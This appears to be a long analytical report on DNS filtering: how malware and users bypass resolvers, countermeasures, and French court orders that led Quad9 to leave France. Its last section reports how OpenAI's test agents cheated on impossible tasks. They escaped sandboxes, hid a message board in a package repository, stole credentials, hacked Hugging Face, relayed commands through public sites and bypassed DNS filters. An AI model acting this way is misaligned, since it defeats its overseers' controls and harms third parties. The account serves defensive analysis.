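Malware can also get its instructions, or the current address of its server, from a message hidden on an ordinary platform, such as in a profile, a comment or a shared document. As with phishing pages on shared platforms, blocking the platform's name would cut off its other users, and suspending the domain would do even more harm. In practice, therefore, no name-based block works against this method. It takes the criminal little effort, but the platform can delete the message and close the account, so the malware needs a backup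 source.

Some malware puts data into DNS lookups. The criminal runs the authoritative server for a domain, and the malware queries long, random-looking names beneath it that contain pieces of stolen files. The approved resolver forwards these queries to that server like any others. Rose and colleagues list signs of this, including an unusually large number of queries from one machine and odd-looking names. Because the queries still go through the resolver, a single wildcard rule against the domain can stop them once somebody notices the activity.

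### Closing the routes

**Redirecting ordinary DNS.** A network can keep clients from reaching other resolvers by controlling port 53, which ordinary DNS uses. Rose and colleagues recommend allowing only authorised servers to send DNS traffic from an organisation's network to the internet. The firewall can drop queries from other machines or redirect them to the approved resolver. With redirection, a laptop set to use 8.8.8.8 still gets answers, but they come from the filtering resolver. This works even if malware changed the settings. Controlling the port also stops clients from running their own resolver in the usual way, because that resolver would have to query authoritative servers over port 53.

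Redirection fails with encrypted DNS if the client checks the resolver's certificate, because the approved resolver can't prove that it is Google's. The network can block port 853 to stop DoT and DoQ, although CISA notes that a client could use DoT on a different port.

**Blocking known encrypted resolvers.** A network can block the addresses of known DoH resolvers, and Rose and colleagues suggest also using response policy zones to refuse their names. It can't block port 443 itself, because most websites would stop working. Blocking every DoH resolver this way requires a complete list. Hynek and fellow researchers found 131 active DoH resolvers with IPv4 addresses in public lists, but 931 when they scanned the whole IPv4 address space. Of these 931, 251 had no name registered for their address, which suggests that individuals ran them on a small scale. The scan missed resolvers that answer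 only if the client already knows their hostname. Hynek considers these small private resolvers the main reason nobody can block DoH entirely.

Private DoH resolvers may be less useful to malware than they seem. If a criminal sets one up and writes its address into the malware, defenders can find and block that address as they would a command-and-control server's. A large public DoH resolver is harder to block, because other people on the network may depend on it. A company that forbids all outside resolvers can block the large ones without much loss, so a list of well-known resolvers is worth having even if it is incomplete.

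Companies can also recognise DoH traffic to any server by decrypting web traffic at the edge of the network, inspecting it and encrypting it again. But this requires the company's root certificate on every device and exposes far more than DNS queries to inspection.

**Browser signals.** A network can signal Firefox not to use DoH by having its resolver give a special answer for a test name that Firefox looks up. Firefox then goes back to the operating system's resolver. The signal affects only copies of Firefox with default settings, so someone who chose DoH deliberately can keep it. This seems a fair compromise for a filter meant to help people. Malware can ignore the signal, and attackers can misuse it. Both Firefox and Chrome may also return to unencrypted DNS if encrypted lookups fail, so whoever runs a hostile wireless network could force a browser to send its queries unencrypted. CISA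 therefore tells agencies to disable this fallback on their own devices.

**Device management.** An employer can set the resolver on its devices centrally and stop staff from changing it. On Windows, central policies for Firefox and Chrome override the user's choices. A Firefox configuration file may set only defaults, so CISA advises agencies to check that nobody has changed them. It also advises testing each new browser version before installing it widely, because an update can change how the browser uses DNS. These controls work well against accidents and curious employees. However, malware with its own DNS code can ignore browser settings, and malware with full control of the device may be able to change the device's other settings.

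**Egress filtering.** The strictest measure is to let clients connect only to addresses that the approved resolver has returned.

1. A laptop asks the resolver for florist.example.
2. The resolver checks its rules, returns the address and tells the firewall about it.
3. The firewall allows the laptop to connect to that address for a limited time.
4. Malware on the laptop tries to connect directly to 192.0.2.44. The resolver never gave the laptop this address, so the firewall drops the connection.

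If a client can connect only to addresses the resolver has returned, it cannot use fixed addresses, peer-to-peer contact or unlisted DoH resolvers, and the network doesn't need a list of them. The client also cannot use a VPN unless the resolver has returned the address of the VPN's server. Messages sent through platforms still get through, because the resolver returns the platform's address. Traffic to a malicious site also gets through if the site shares an address with a permitted one.

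A firewall that allows connections only to recently looked-up addresses also blocks some legitimate programs. Video calls and games often connect users directly to each other, some software has addresses written into it, and a program may keep using an address after the firewall's permission has expired. An office would need a long list of exceptions, but a server or heating controller that contacts only a few services would need hardly any.

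For industrial equipment and connected devices, Rose and colleagues suggest a DNS filter that allows only the systems each device needs. A response policy zone can do this with pass-through rules for the permitted names and a wildcard that refuses everything else. When this is combined with egress filtering, malware on a heating controller can reach very few destinations.

### Managed networks and home connections

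| Countermeasure | What it stops | Managed network | Home connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting or blocking port 53 | Other resolvers and self-run resolvers | Practical | Possible on some home routers, but a provider would override its customers' choices |
| Blocking port 853 | DoT and DoQ | Practical | As above |
| Blocking known DoH resolvers | DoH to well-known services | Practical but incomplete | Cuts off customers who chose those services |
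| Browser signal | DoH that Firefox turned on by default | Practical | Practical for a provider |
| Device management | Changes by users and ordinary software | Practical on the employer's own devices | Mostly limited to parental controls |
| Egress filtering by DNS answers | Fixed addresses, peer-to-peer contact and most VPNs | Best for servers and single-purpose devices | Rarely practical |

Managed networks can use several of these measures together because one organisation controls the resolver, the firewall and most of the devices. NSA and CISA recommend that companies block outbound traffic on ports 53 and 853, block traffic to unauthorised DoH servers, and set browser policies. CISA proposes that agencies first send their lookups to the protective resolver and then block the alternatives. For guest wireless networks, it advises the same blocking and a separate address range, so that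 security staff can tell visitors' traffic from the agency's.

The office firewall no longer protects a laptop once it leaves the building. CISA recommends a cloud security service that handles the laptop's lookups from any location. An employer can also send the laptop's traffic back to the office through a VPN, although this can slow the connection. The employer chooses where this VPN leads, so the laptop keeps using the filtering resolver.

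On a home connection, the provider controls the network but not the devices, and customers may have good reasons to choose another resolver. Redirecting all ordinary DNS traffic would protect some infected devices, but it would also divert queries from customers who chose Quad9, which may filter better than the provider does. It seems better for the provider to filter by default, send the browser signal and leave customers' deliberate choices alone. A household that doesn't trust its cheap television box can redirect that box's DNS traffic on its own router, if the router allows it.

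### Estimating how much gets blocked

A rough estimate multiplies three shares:

share of malicious lookups blocked = C × L × S

C is the share of clients whose normal resolver filters. L is the share of malicious lookups whose names are on the resolver's blocklist in time to be blocked. S is the share of lookups that don't bypass the resolver. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Case | C | L | S | Blocked |
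|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing campaign against the public | 30% | 40% | 98% | 11.8% |
| Malware that uses the device's settings | 30% | 70% | 95% | 20.0% |
| Criminal operator's own servers | 10% | 70% | 5% | 0.35% |

The malware has a higher L than the phishing campaign because command-and-control domains often stay in use for longer. Its S is below 100 per cent because some of the malware may switch to another method. For the criminal's servers, C is the share of hosting companies that provide a filtering resolver by default, and S is low because the operator can choose another resolver.

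Avoidance hardly matters in the phishing case. If nobody avoided the resolver, the share blocked would rise only from 11.8 to 12 per cent, while doubling coverage would raise it to 23.5 per cent. An employer that covers all its staff would block about 39 per cent with the same list, and could improve on that mainly by getting names listed sooner. For the criminal's servers, even complete coverage and a perfect list would block only 5 per cent.

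Malware that connects to a fixed IP address makes no lookup, so these figures leave it out. Including it requires counting attempts to contact a malicious server instead of lookups, and treating a direct connection as a way of avoiding the resolver. If half of the attempts in the malware case went to fixed addresses, S would fall to 47.5 per cent and the share blocked to about 10 per cent.

The factors are also not independent, so their averages alone don't determine the share of phishing lookups blocked. Suppose that L is 40 per cent across all clients but 60 per cent among those with a filter, perhaps because criminals send them older and better-known links. The filter would then block 17.6 per cent of the phishing lookups, not 11.8. If criminals saved their newest domains for well-protected offices, L might be 20 per cent among filtered clients with the same overall average, and the share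 blocked would be 5.9 per cent.

The multiplication is exact only if L is measured among lookups by clients with a filter, and S among their lookups of listed names. Published figures usually describe a whole population instead. They also make it easy to count the same person twice. Someone who has switched from the provider's filter to Google's resolver should lower either C or S, depending on how they are defined, but not both.

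S can also change in response to C and L. Criminals have little reason to add DoH or a peer-to-peer system to malware while few resolvers block their domains. As coverage grows and lists improve, the extra work becomes more worthwhile, so an estimate that raises C and L but leaves S unchanged will probably overstate the protection against malware. Phishing victims have no reason to avoid the filter, so their S should stay high unless browsers or VPNs move them to an unfiltered resolver.

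## Court orders against resolvers and Quad9's withdrawal from France

When French internet providers began blocking pirate sports streams under court orders in 2022, some customers got around the blocks by switching to public resolvers. Broadcasters then asked the courts to make those resolvers block the streams too.

A resolver that filters malware already has the tools to comply with a court order to block pirated streams. It can refuse the name of a site that shows pirated tennis with the same kind of rule it uses to refuse parcel-refund.example, a site that steals card details. A Paris judge made this point against Quad9 in October 2026. According to Clubic (2026), a French technology site, the judge saw a contradiction in Quad9's claim that it could not block the streams, because it already filters malicious domains worldwide.

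Quad9 objects to content blocking mainly because users haven't consented to it. Quad9's *The Danger of Content Blocking Measures by DNS Recursive Resolvers* (2023) argues that people choose its service for protection from malware, whereas a content block imposes someone else's standards on them. The Internet Society similarly distinguishes voluntary filtering, where a user or network picks the blocklist and can change it or turn it off, from mandated blocking, where the state decides for everybody. This is a good reason to treat the two differently in law, but it doesn't make a court's list harder to apply. If an operator leaves a country rather than apply the list, people there also lose the malware filter.

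### Sony Music against Quad9

In 2021 a Hamburg court granted Sony Music an injunction requiring Quad9 to stop resolving canna.to, a site Sony accused of copyright infringement. Quad9 is Swiss and has no German office, the site's servers were outside Germany, and .to is Tonga's top-level domain. Sony could still pursue Quad9 under the Lugano Convention, a treaty that allows civil claims across borders.

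Quad9 responded by using GeoIP, which estimates a client's country from its IP address, to block the names only for clients in Germany. Sony got around this with a VPN, and the court fined Quad9, according to IT-Administrator's *Angeordnete DNS-Sperre* (2026). On 1 March 2023 the Leipzig Regional Court also ruled for Sony and held Quad9 liable as a wrongdoer. Quad9 (2023) complained that the court had punished it for VPNs it couldn't control. It then blocked the names worldwide because it considered the ruling too vague to risk a narrower block.

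The Higher Regional Court in Dresden reversed the Leipzig decision in December 2023. As Quad9 summarises the judgment, a resolver does not play a "central role" in the infringement and has the same protection from liability as an internet access provider. The court also found that Sony had not done enough to pursue the company hosting the site. Quad9 removed the blocks, but acknowledged that a court could still order a resolver to block a site, though only after a rightsholder has tried and failed to stop the site's operator and host. The case had taken more than two years and cost Quad9 hundreds of thousands of euros.

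### France turns to public resolvers

Quad9's strongest argument in Germany, that it was not responsible for the infringement, is of little use in France. Article L. 333-10 of the French sports code lets broadcasters facing serious and repeated piracy of sports events ask a court for proportionate measures from anyone able to help stop it, whether or not that party has done anything wrong.

In May 2024, at the request of the broadcaster Canal+, the Paris court ordered Google, Cloudflare and Cisco to block pirate sports sites on their public resolvers. Cisco withdrew its OpenDNS service from France instead of complying. Bortzmeyer (2024), in *OpenDNS plus accessible depuis la France*, reported on 28 June that OpenDNS no longer answered queries from French addresses.

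That December the court issued similar orders against Quad9 and Vercara, which runs another public resolver. According to Next's *Streaming sportif* (2024), Canal+ listed 18, 24 and 36 sites in three cases about football and rugby, and the operators had three days to act. The orders covered only access from French territory, but Quad9 blocked the sites worldwide, saying it had no way to limit the block to France. It also said it did not want to leave France, as Cisco had, because leaving would expose users to the threats it normally blocks.

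By autumn 2025, Quad9 had skipped one French hearing because it couldn't afford to defend itself. Quad9 argues in TorrentFreak's *DNS Provider Quad9 Sees Piracy Blocking Orders as “Existential Threat”* that Google, Cloudflare and Cisco can treat such cases as a business expense, but a small non-profit can't.

The larger companies did appeal, and the Paris Court of Appeal rejected all five appeals on 27 March 2026. Cloudflare and Cisco had argued that a resolver is neutral and passive, like a phone book. The court considered this irrelevant because the law applies to any service that can help. Google had argued that users could switch to a VPN or another resolver. The court replied that people can get around any filter and that "this possibility does not render the measures in question ineffective", as quoted in a Techdirt article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted.

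Cisco also claimed that it would need 64 person-weeks of engineering to limit blocks to France. According to a copy of TorrentFreak's report hosted on chat.macaw.me, the court found no objective evidence for that estimate and noted that Cisco already sells DNS filtering to companies.

On 17 April the Paris court issued 18 more orders for Canal+, covering Formula 1 and MotoGP. Two required Whalebone, the Czech company that runs DNS4EU, to block 37 domains in total. Two others were against Quad9. All four were default judgments, because neither operator had defended itself. Google, Cloudflare and several VPN companies contested their orders and also lost.

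### From six domains to 58

On 13 May 2026 the broadcaster beIN Sports obtained an order requiring several resolvers, including those of Google, DNS4EU and Quad9, to block six domains that streamed women's tennis. The order applied until the season ended on 14 November. Arcom, the French broadcasting regulator, can add domains to such an order while it is in force, and the list grew to 58 domains.

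Google and DNS4EU complied, but Quad9 blocked nothing, as its chief technical officer confirmed to the court. Quad9 had appealed the order but still had to obey it while the appeal was pending. The judge rejected Quad9's offer to negotiate the method of blocking with Arcom's help.

On 21 October the court imposed a penalty on Quad9 of 1,000 euros a day until 14 November, up to a maximum of 24,000 euros. The broadcaster beIN had asked for 10,000 euros a day for each of the 58 domains, or 580,000 euros a day. The judge said that Quad9 had to make an effort to block the sites, not guarantee that nobody could reach them, and that it had made no effort.

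The next day, the foundation announced in a notice on Quad9's *News* page, headed "Farewell, France", that it would stop serving users in France on 24 November. It said it would not block the domains before then, even if this meant paying the penalty.

By 24 November the tennis order had been over for ten days, so Quad9 didn't leave to escape its penalty. Other resolvers were already lifting their blocks. Google's went from 91 blocked domains on 28 October to 22 on 23 November, according to TorrentFreak's figures in CNews' *Популярный DNS-сервис ушел из Франции, чтобы не бороться с «пиратством»* (2026). Quad9 was more worried about roughly 20 other French cases against it and other resolvers, which sought blocks on hundreds of domains. It said it could not survive the possible penalties. A Premier League season lasts more than nine months, so even at 1,000 euros a day, ignoring one order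 for a whole season could cost about 280,000 euros.

The operators responded to the French orders in very different ways:

| Operator | Response | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Blocks the listed names | Clients in France lose those names |
| Cloudflare | Says it blocks sites on its content delivery network, not on its resolver 1.1.1.1 | Visitors lose sites that use that network |
| Whalebone (DNS4EU) | Blocks the listed names worldwide | All its users lose those names |
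| Cisco (OpenDNS) | Left France in June 2024 | Clients in France lose the whole service |
| Quad9 | Blocked worldwide in 2024, refused in the beIN case, then left | Clients in France lose the whole service |

### Partial blocks and foreign users

The Court of Appeal was right that a block doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful, and protective DNS depends on the same reasoning. But unlike phishing victims, people looking for a free stream of a tennis match want to get around the filter, and courts issued these orders partly because viewers had already switched resolvers to avoid earlier blocks. A piracy block therefore probably stops a smaller share of the people it targets than a phishing block does.

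Quad9 and the Internet Society also object that the streams stay online and can return under new names, a weakness that malware filters share. The growth from six domains to 58 supports this objection, but it also shows that an order can be extended to a site's new names. Quad9 wants rightsholders to go after the companies that host the streams, which can remove them for everyone. That is the better remedy when the host cooperates. A court still has to decide what to do when the host doesn't, and even the Dresden ruling seems to allow a resolver block then.

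Mistaken blocks are harder to correct under a court order. An employer can override an error in a malware list with a pass-through rule, but it can't change what a court has ordered a public resolver to block. Clubic reports that in October 2024 someone mistakenly reported a Google subdomain to Italy's anti-piracy system, and Google Drive was unavailable for several hours. The risk may grow as blocking gets faster. France adopted a law in July 2026 that will replace Arcom's checks with an automated process, though the law had not taken effect by late November. A study for a committee of the European Parliament recommends blocking within 30 minutes, with safeguards such as a right of appeal.

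The territorial objection is that a worldwide block applies French law to people in other countries. The French orders covered only access from France, but the operators themselves extended the blocks worldwide. Whalebone confirmed that its blocks apply worldwide in a statement quoted in TorrentFreak's *EU-Funded DNS Provider Must Block Pirate Sites, French Court Rules*. DNS4EU users in Belgium or the Czech Republic therefore also lose access to sites blocked in a dispute over French broadcasting rights.

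But the courts can't ignore that an order limited to France will affect users elsewhere if a small operator finds a worldwide block cheapest. Sony had explicitly demanded a worldwide block, arguing that GeoIP could not reliably identify German users. The Internet Society's *Sony's Case Against Quad9* warns that a single content policy on one resolver can change the internet for users everywhere.

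### Can Quad9 tell who is in France?

Quad9 has described its ability to locate users in different ways:

- In 2023 it said it had put "best-in-class GeoIP technology" in place to block names for users in Germany.
- In December 2024 it said it had no geographic blocking methods.
- In October 2026 it said it kept no database of users and so could not tell which queries came from France.
- Since 24 November 2026 it has used GeoIP to refuse queries from French addresses.

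A French client now gets a refusal with the Extended DNS Error code for "Prohibited" and a short explanation. CNews notes that GeoIP errors let some people in France still use Quad9 and block people abroad who use a French VPN.

Quad9 can therefore usually tell from a query's IP address whether the client is in France, without needing a database of users. It can't locate every client with certainty, but the French court didn't require that. On 17 September the same court had refused to penalise Cloudflare in the Formula 1 and MotoGP cases, because technical intermediaries are obliged to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result. IT-Administrator reports that the judge in the beIN case found that Quad9 had not proved that a geographically limited block was impossible.

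Quad9 had some reason to be wary of relying on GeoIP, since a German court had fined it for an imperfect GeoIP block. But the French rulings suggest that such a block would have satisfied the Paris court. GeoIP errors would also have done less harm under a block than they do under the withdrawal. A user in Belgium whom GeoIP wrongly places in France now loses every lookup through Quad9, rather than only lookups for 58 streaming domains.

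Response policy zones could limit a block to one country. The operator would configure three zones in this order:

1. The usual malware rules.
2. Pass-through rules for all client addresses outside France.
3. The names in the French orders.

The first zone would still protect everyone from parcel-refund.example. If a client in Belgium asked for a listed stream, the second zone would let the query through, while a French client's query would reach the third zone and fail. The second zone would need a very long list of address ranges, which somebody would have to keep up to date. Quad9 would also have to run all this on every one of its clusters and set up something similar for its unfiltered service. Refusing French addresses altogether is much simpler. The extra work may well matter to a small foundation, but it doesn't make the block impossible.

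Quad9's remaining objection is one of principle and doesn't depend on GeoIP. Quad9 calls DNS resolution a neutral service and says it refuses to alter its answers or lie to users about them. Taken literally, this conflicts with Quad9's own practice of answering that phishing domains don't exist. It makes more sense as a promise to change answers only for threats that users want blocked. Applying a French piracy list would break that promise, even if Quad9 applied it only in France.

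### What French users lost

Quad9 had protected French users for free for almost nine years. Nobody has published how many French users it had, and Clubic calls its share of the French market tiny. But Quad9 released a partial list of French networks that used it, based on about an hour of traffic. The list included the electricity company EDF, the railway SNCF, the state employment service, the research network RENATER and hospitals in Marseille. The queries may have come from only a few machines in each network, so the list doesn't show that whole organisations depended on Quad9.

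The withdrawal also covers Quad9's unfiltered addresses. A device that used only Quad9 can no longer look up any names, so websites don't load even though the connection works. People can fix a laptop quickly once they know the cause, but they may have forgotten that they entered 9.9.9.9 in a thermostat or security system years ago. Quad9 has no list of users, so it couldn't warn them directly. Visitors from abroad can have the same problem on hotel Wi-Fi, though their phones usually keep working on mobile data because most providers route roaming traffic through the home country.

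Some people used Quad9 without having chosen it, because Mullvad Browser has sent its users' queries there by default since version 16.0, according to Clubic's *Si vous êtes chez Mullvad, pensez à vérifier votre DNS*. The browser's maker, the Swedish VPN company Mullvad, closed its own public resolver on 2 November, three weeks before Quad9 left France. In *Shutting down our public encrypted DNS servers and sponsoring Quad9 instead*, Mullvad explains that it preferred to give the money to a specialist rather than duplicate Quad9's work.

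French users who lost access to Quad9 can switch to DNS4EU, a European resolver that also filters malicious domains. Quad9 therefore seems too pessimistic in regretting that it left them without an alternative that protects both their security and their privacy under European law. But users have to make the switch themselves, and some will go back to their internet provider's resolver, which may not filter at all. Their internet connection will work again, so they may not notice that the protection is gone.

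### Relying on a charity

Quad9 provides a security service to hospitals and state bodies, but relies on donations and sponsorship to fund it. The German case cost many times the maximum French penalty, and Quad9 said such cases took money it needed to expand its network. It also lost a case in April 2026 without presenting its arguments to the court. In *A Letter from the GM* (2025), Quad9's general manager asked European legislators for legal protection, but a change in the law would come too late for the current French cases.

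Some alternatives to Quad9 have been no more dependable. Dns0.eu, a free French resolver from the founders of the DNS company NextDNS, closed in October 2025 for lack of time and resources, without any pressure from a court. Large companies can afford the lawyers and engineers, but OpenDNS left France even though it belonged to one. A commercial operator may also decide that a free service in one country isn't worth the trouble.

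Organisations such as EDF can protect themselves by running their own resolver and subscribing to a blocklist through a response policy zone. If the blocklist supplier leaves, they can replace the list without changing the settings on every device. At least, they should choose a second filtering resolver in advance and check which devices use the current one. Home users are better off with a filter from their internet provider, if it offers one, because the provider can change its list or supplier without them having to do anything.

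Quad9 is still appealing and hopes to return if France stops making resolvers enforce broadcasters' rights at their own expense. Other countries may follow the French approach. Google, Cloudflare and Cisco face penalties under a Belgian order if they don't block certain domains by early January 2027, and all three have appealed.

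## Which channels of AI agents a resolver could cut off

A filtering resolver can block a domain name for any client, including an AI agent, which is a program in which a language model chooses each action and other software carries it out. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got around their network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Reports on this and related incidents describe the agents' connections in enough detail to check how many a DNS block could have stopped.

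A resolver can block a connection only if the connection starts with a DNS lookup. The block harms few other people only if the domain is the agent's own, and it lasts only if someone other than the agent chooses which resolver the agent uses. The table applies the first two conditions to the connections an unauthorised agent may need.

| Connection to | Needs a domain name? | Whose name? | Basis |
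|---|---|---|---|
| A model service | Yes, unless the agent has its own copy of a model | The model company's | Observed attempts |
| Rented computing | To order it, yes; to use it, often not | The hosting company's | Partly observed: agents took over someone else's rented machine |
| Other agents | Usually | The site that holds their messages | Observed |
| Compromised machines | Usually | The agent's own or a platform's | Observed, through a platform |
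| Customers and human helpers | Yes | The agent's own or a platform's | Inferred from phishing |
| Payment services | Usually | The payment company's | Inferred from botnets |

Most of these names belong to companies with many other customers, so a public resolver can't refuse to resolve a payment company's name just to stop one agent from being paid. The payment company, however, can freeze the agent's account, and a model company can cut off a customer or stop running a model. Cryptocurrency is harder to stop because the agent can send a payment through any of thousands of computers, which it can contact by IP address.

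The last two rows have no direct evidence because the agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to pass tests and had little need for customers or money.

### A message board inside the network

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat.

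Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

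The board was inside Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI ran on its own network so that agents could install software without contacting the public internet. Agents posted messages by creating directories in the repository's cache with the text in their names. This required no more permission than installing a package.

The repository had a hostname, which OpenAI says Hugging Face came across while investigating the attack. The agents presumably looked up the same name to install packages, so OpenAI's resolver could have refused it, but that would have stopped all installs. A more precise rule wasn't possible because the lookup is the same whether the agent then fetches a package or creates a directory, which is the shared-platform problem on a private network. OpenAI eventually accepted the loss of package installs and removed Artifactory from the environment where its agents ran.

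OpenAI had already tried a milder remedy. It took the repository offline on 5 July, after agents had gained administrator access, and switched to a rebuilt copy the next day. By 8 July agents had created a new board there. OpenAI notes that it had trained the model behind these agents while an earlier board existed, so the model may have learned to look for such places. If so, blocking one meeting place would work only temporarily, even on a network the developer fully controls.

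### Other people's names

Outside OpenAI's network, the agents relied on other people's sites. After breaking into Hugging Face's servers, they installed a script that fetched commands every five seconds from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there. The agents read the results from the dataset, so they didn't need to contact the servers directly. OpenAI counts 41 such servers on which agents ran code.

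Hugging Face's resolver could have blocked a command-and-control domain that ordinary malware might have contacted, but this script needed only Hugging Face's own domain name. The company could delete the dataset, but it could hardly stop its servers from looking up its own website. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the command-and-control system as "self-migrating" and "staged on public services", so blocking one of those services might not have stopped it for long.

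The agents also stored code on link shorteners, which turn long web addresses into short ones. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public data, reports that the agents created almost a million links, mainly on one shortener. The investigators recovered more than 80,000 pieces of code from them. Links on one shortener normally share a domain name, so a single rule could have blocked nearly all of the agents' links for a resolver's clients. It would also have blocked everyone else's links on that shortener. Many companies could accept that, but a public resolver would get a lot of complaints.

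Another group of OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki about programming. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki) counts about 18,000 posts and describes this group as separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. The larger figure may include other wikis on the same host.

These agents had a timed research task and could read websites, but OpenAI had not meant them to write anything. They found a way to post on the wiki and used it to share answers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's sandbox relied on the naive assumption that a request to read a web page can't change it.

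A DNS block would have done little harm here. The wiki had received only 20 edits in the previous decade, so hardly anyone would have missed it, although blocking the host's main domain would have affected its other wikis too. But the agents weren't limited to this site. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*, citing Reuters, reports that researchers had identified between 18 and 23 sites that agents may have used. They include a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and link shorteners run by two universities. The web has many forgotten pages that anyone can edit, and adding them to a blocklist one at a time after agents have used them would be slow.

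### A developer's closed test network

A developer that tests agents on its own network chooses the resolver and controls the firewall. It also knows roughly what the agents need, so it can resolve only a few names. DNS blocking can do the most in this setting, provided the developer also uses egress filtering.

On 9 July, an agent that had gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls denied the connection. The agent then exploited flaws in Artifactory to make the repository send requests for it.

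With this kind of relay, the repository looks up the outside name instead of the sandbox, using whichever resolver its administrators configured. A strict filter on the sandbox alone would never receive the query, so the developer has to restrict the lookups and connections of every service the sandbox can reach.

Suppose a laboratory lets its sandboxes look up only packages.lab.example, its own repository. The repository may look up only registry.example, the public collection it copies software from. Firewalls restrict both to the addresses those names resolve to.

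| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Look up paste.example, a public site for sharing text | The resolver refuses |
| Connect straight to 192.0.2.44 | The firewall drops the connection |
| Make the repository fetch a page from paste.example | The repository's resolver refuses |
| Leave a message for another agent in the repository | Succeeds |
| Make the repository fetch a file that somebody has uploaded to registry.example | Succeeds |

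The last case matters because anyone can publish on many software registries. OpenAI reports that its agents used a leaked login to store code and data on an outside storage platform, and that Artifactory fetched some of this material for them. Even a very short list of permitted names can include a site where an agent, or somebody helping it, can leave material. The fourth case needs a different fix, such as a separate repository for each agent or one that agents can't write to.

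The agents also have to be unable to change the controls. On 19 July agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems and created load balancers, which direct traffic from the internet to internal servers. This may have exposed part of the research environment. OpenAI is now limiting outbound access to approved destinations with two independent layers of isolation, and is adding controls to stop the machines that run agents from changing their own network boundaries.

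On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past DNS filtering that helped keep it off the live internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI has since restricted DNS queries to a short list of domains and record types, as Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports. A closed network should probably have had such a list from the start.

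### A company's managed network

An unauthorised agent on a company's network may be an outsider's agent that has broken in or one of the company's own agents that has exceeded its instructions. In either case, the company chooses the resolver and can enforce that choice with the measures described earlier. But its staff need most of the web, so it can't limit every laptop to a short list of permitted names.

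Some machines can be restricted to a list of permitted destinations. GitLab (2026), which sells tools for software developers, points out that any system that runs code behind such a list has the same structure as OpenAI's sandbox. Its examples include the machines that automatically build and test a company's software. These usually contact a small number of services, so OpenAI's rules could work for them with few exceptions. They also share the sandbox's weakness, because a flaw in a permitted service can provide a way out.

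For laptops, the company can block whole categories of service that its staff don't need. OpenAI found that the agents' outside relay forwarded requests through short-lived tunnels and returned results through public text-sharing sites and webhooks, which are web addresses that accept data from other programs. The company could block the best-known such services, along with link shorteners and any model providers it doesn't use. It wouldn't have to work out which of them an agent was using, but developers would need exceptions because they use webhooks and tunnels for ordinary work.

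In *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, Crosley writes that a list of permitted network connections kept the agents out of Hugging Face's production database. This is a blogger's summary and concerns connections rather than DNS lookups, but it is consistent with the argument that a name filter needs egress rules alongside it.

The agents also stole credentials for Hugging Face's VPN and used them to add an outside machine to the company's network. A filtering resolver would have done little to stop this. If the outside machine used the company's resolver at all, it would have looked like any other client.

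### A rented server

An AI agent that rents a server, or a person who rents one on its behalf, can normally choose the server's resolver. A DNS filter would therefore probably stop as little there as on a criminal's own servers.

In the nearest case in 2026, agents exploited an application that required no login, run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. They gained full control of the customer's container and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. With that control, they could probably have changed the container's DNS settings to bypass a filter if there had been one. Modal's own systems were not breached.

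A hosting company would do better to shut down an agent's server than to force all its customers to use a filtering resolver, because many customers run software that needs unusual names or its own DNS. Shutting down the server affects only one customer and stops all of the server's connections at once, including those made directly to IP addresses. The company still has to act promptly, and an agent with several servers may already have moved to another one.

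The victim's resolver doesn't help much either. When a rented server connects to a company's public website, the company receives the connection without looking up the server's name. The victim's DNS matters only once a compromised machine on its network has to contact something outside. In Hugging Face's case, the machine contacted the company's own platform. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the hacked container had no direct network path to the servers it controlled, and that the results came back through Hugging Face's programming interface and datasets.

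### A website the agent runs for the public

Suppose an AI agent registers parcel-cover.example and sells worthless insurance there. The agent controls the site, but each visitor, or their employer or internet provider, chooses the resolver that looks up the domain. As with phishing, the victims have no reason to get around a block.

The domain name also belongs only to the agent, so blocking it harms nobody else. This makes a public site the best target outside a managed network. The block will work less well if the agent sells something customers want, such as stolen films or cheap hacked accounts, because they can switch resolvers, as viewers of pirated sport did in France.

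Agents could respond to blocking by registering new domains, which would be easier with a bulletproof registrar. Software can register names faster than a person can, but criminals already automate this work, so it isn't clear that an agent would have much advantage over them.

All this is inference from phishing. On 26 May, the agents deployed a small application on Hugging Face's public hosting service, but they used it to relay their own requests rather than to run a business looking for customers.

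### Which names would go on the list?

The blocklists described earlier sort names by the threat they pose, such as phishing, malware or command and control, and have no category specifically for names that AI agents use. That may not matter for many harmful agents. If an agent runs a domain that sends instructions to hacked machines, a supplier can list it as a command-and-control domain without knowing whether a person or a model controls it. The fake insurance site could likewise be listed as a scam.

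A separate category would be useful mainly for sites that are harmless in themselves, like the German wiki, but it would be hard to define. Many people use agents with permission, and agents routinely visit ordinary websites, so a list of every site they use would contain a large part of the web. Limiting the list to sites that unauthorised agents use would require someone to find out which agents had permission.

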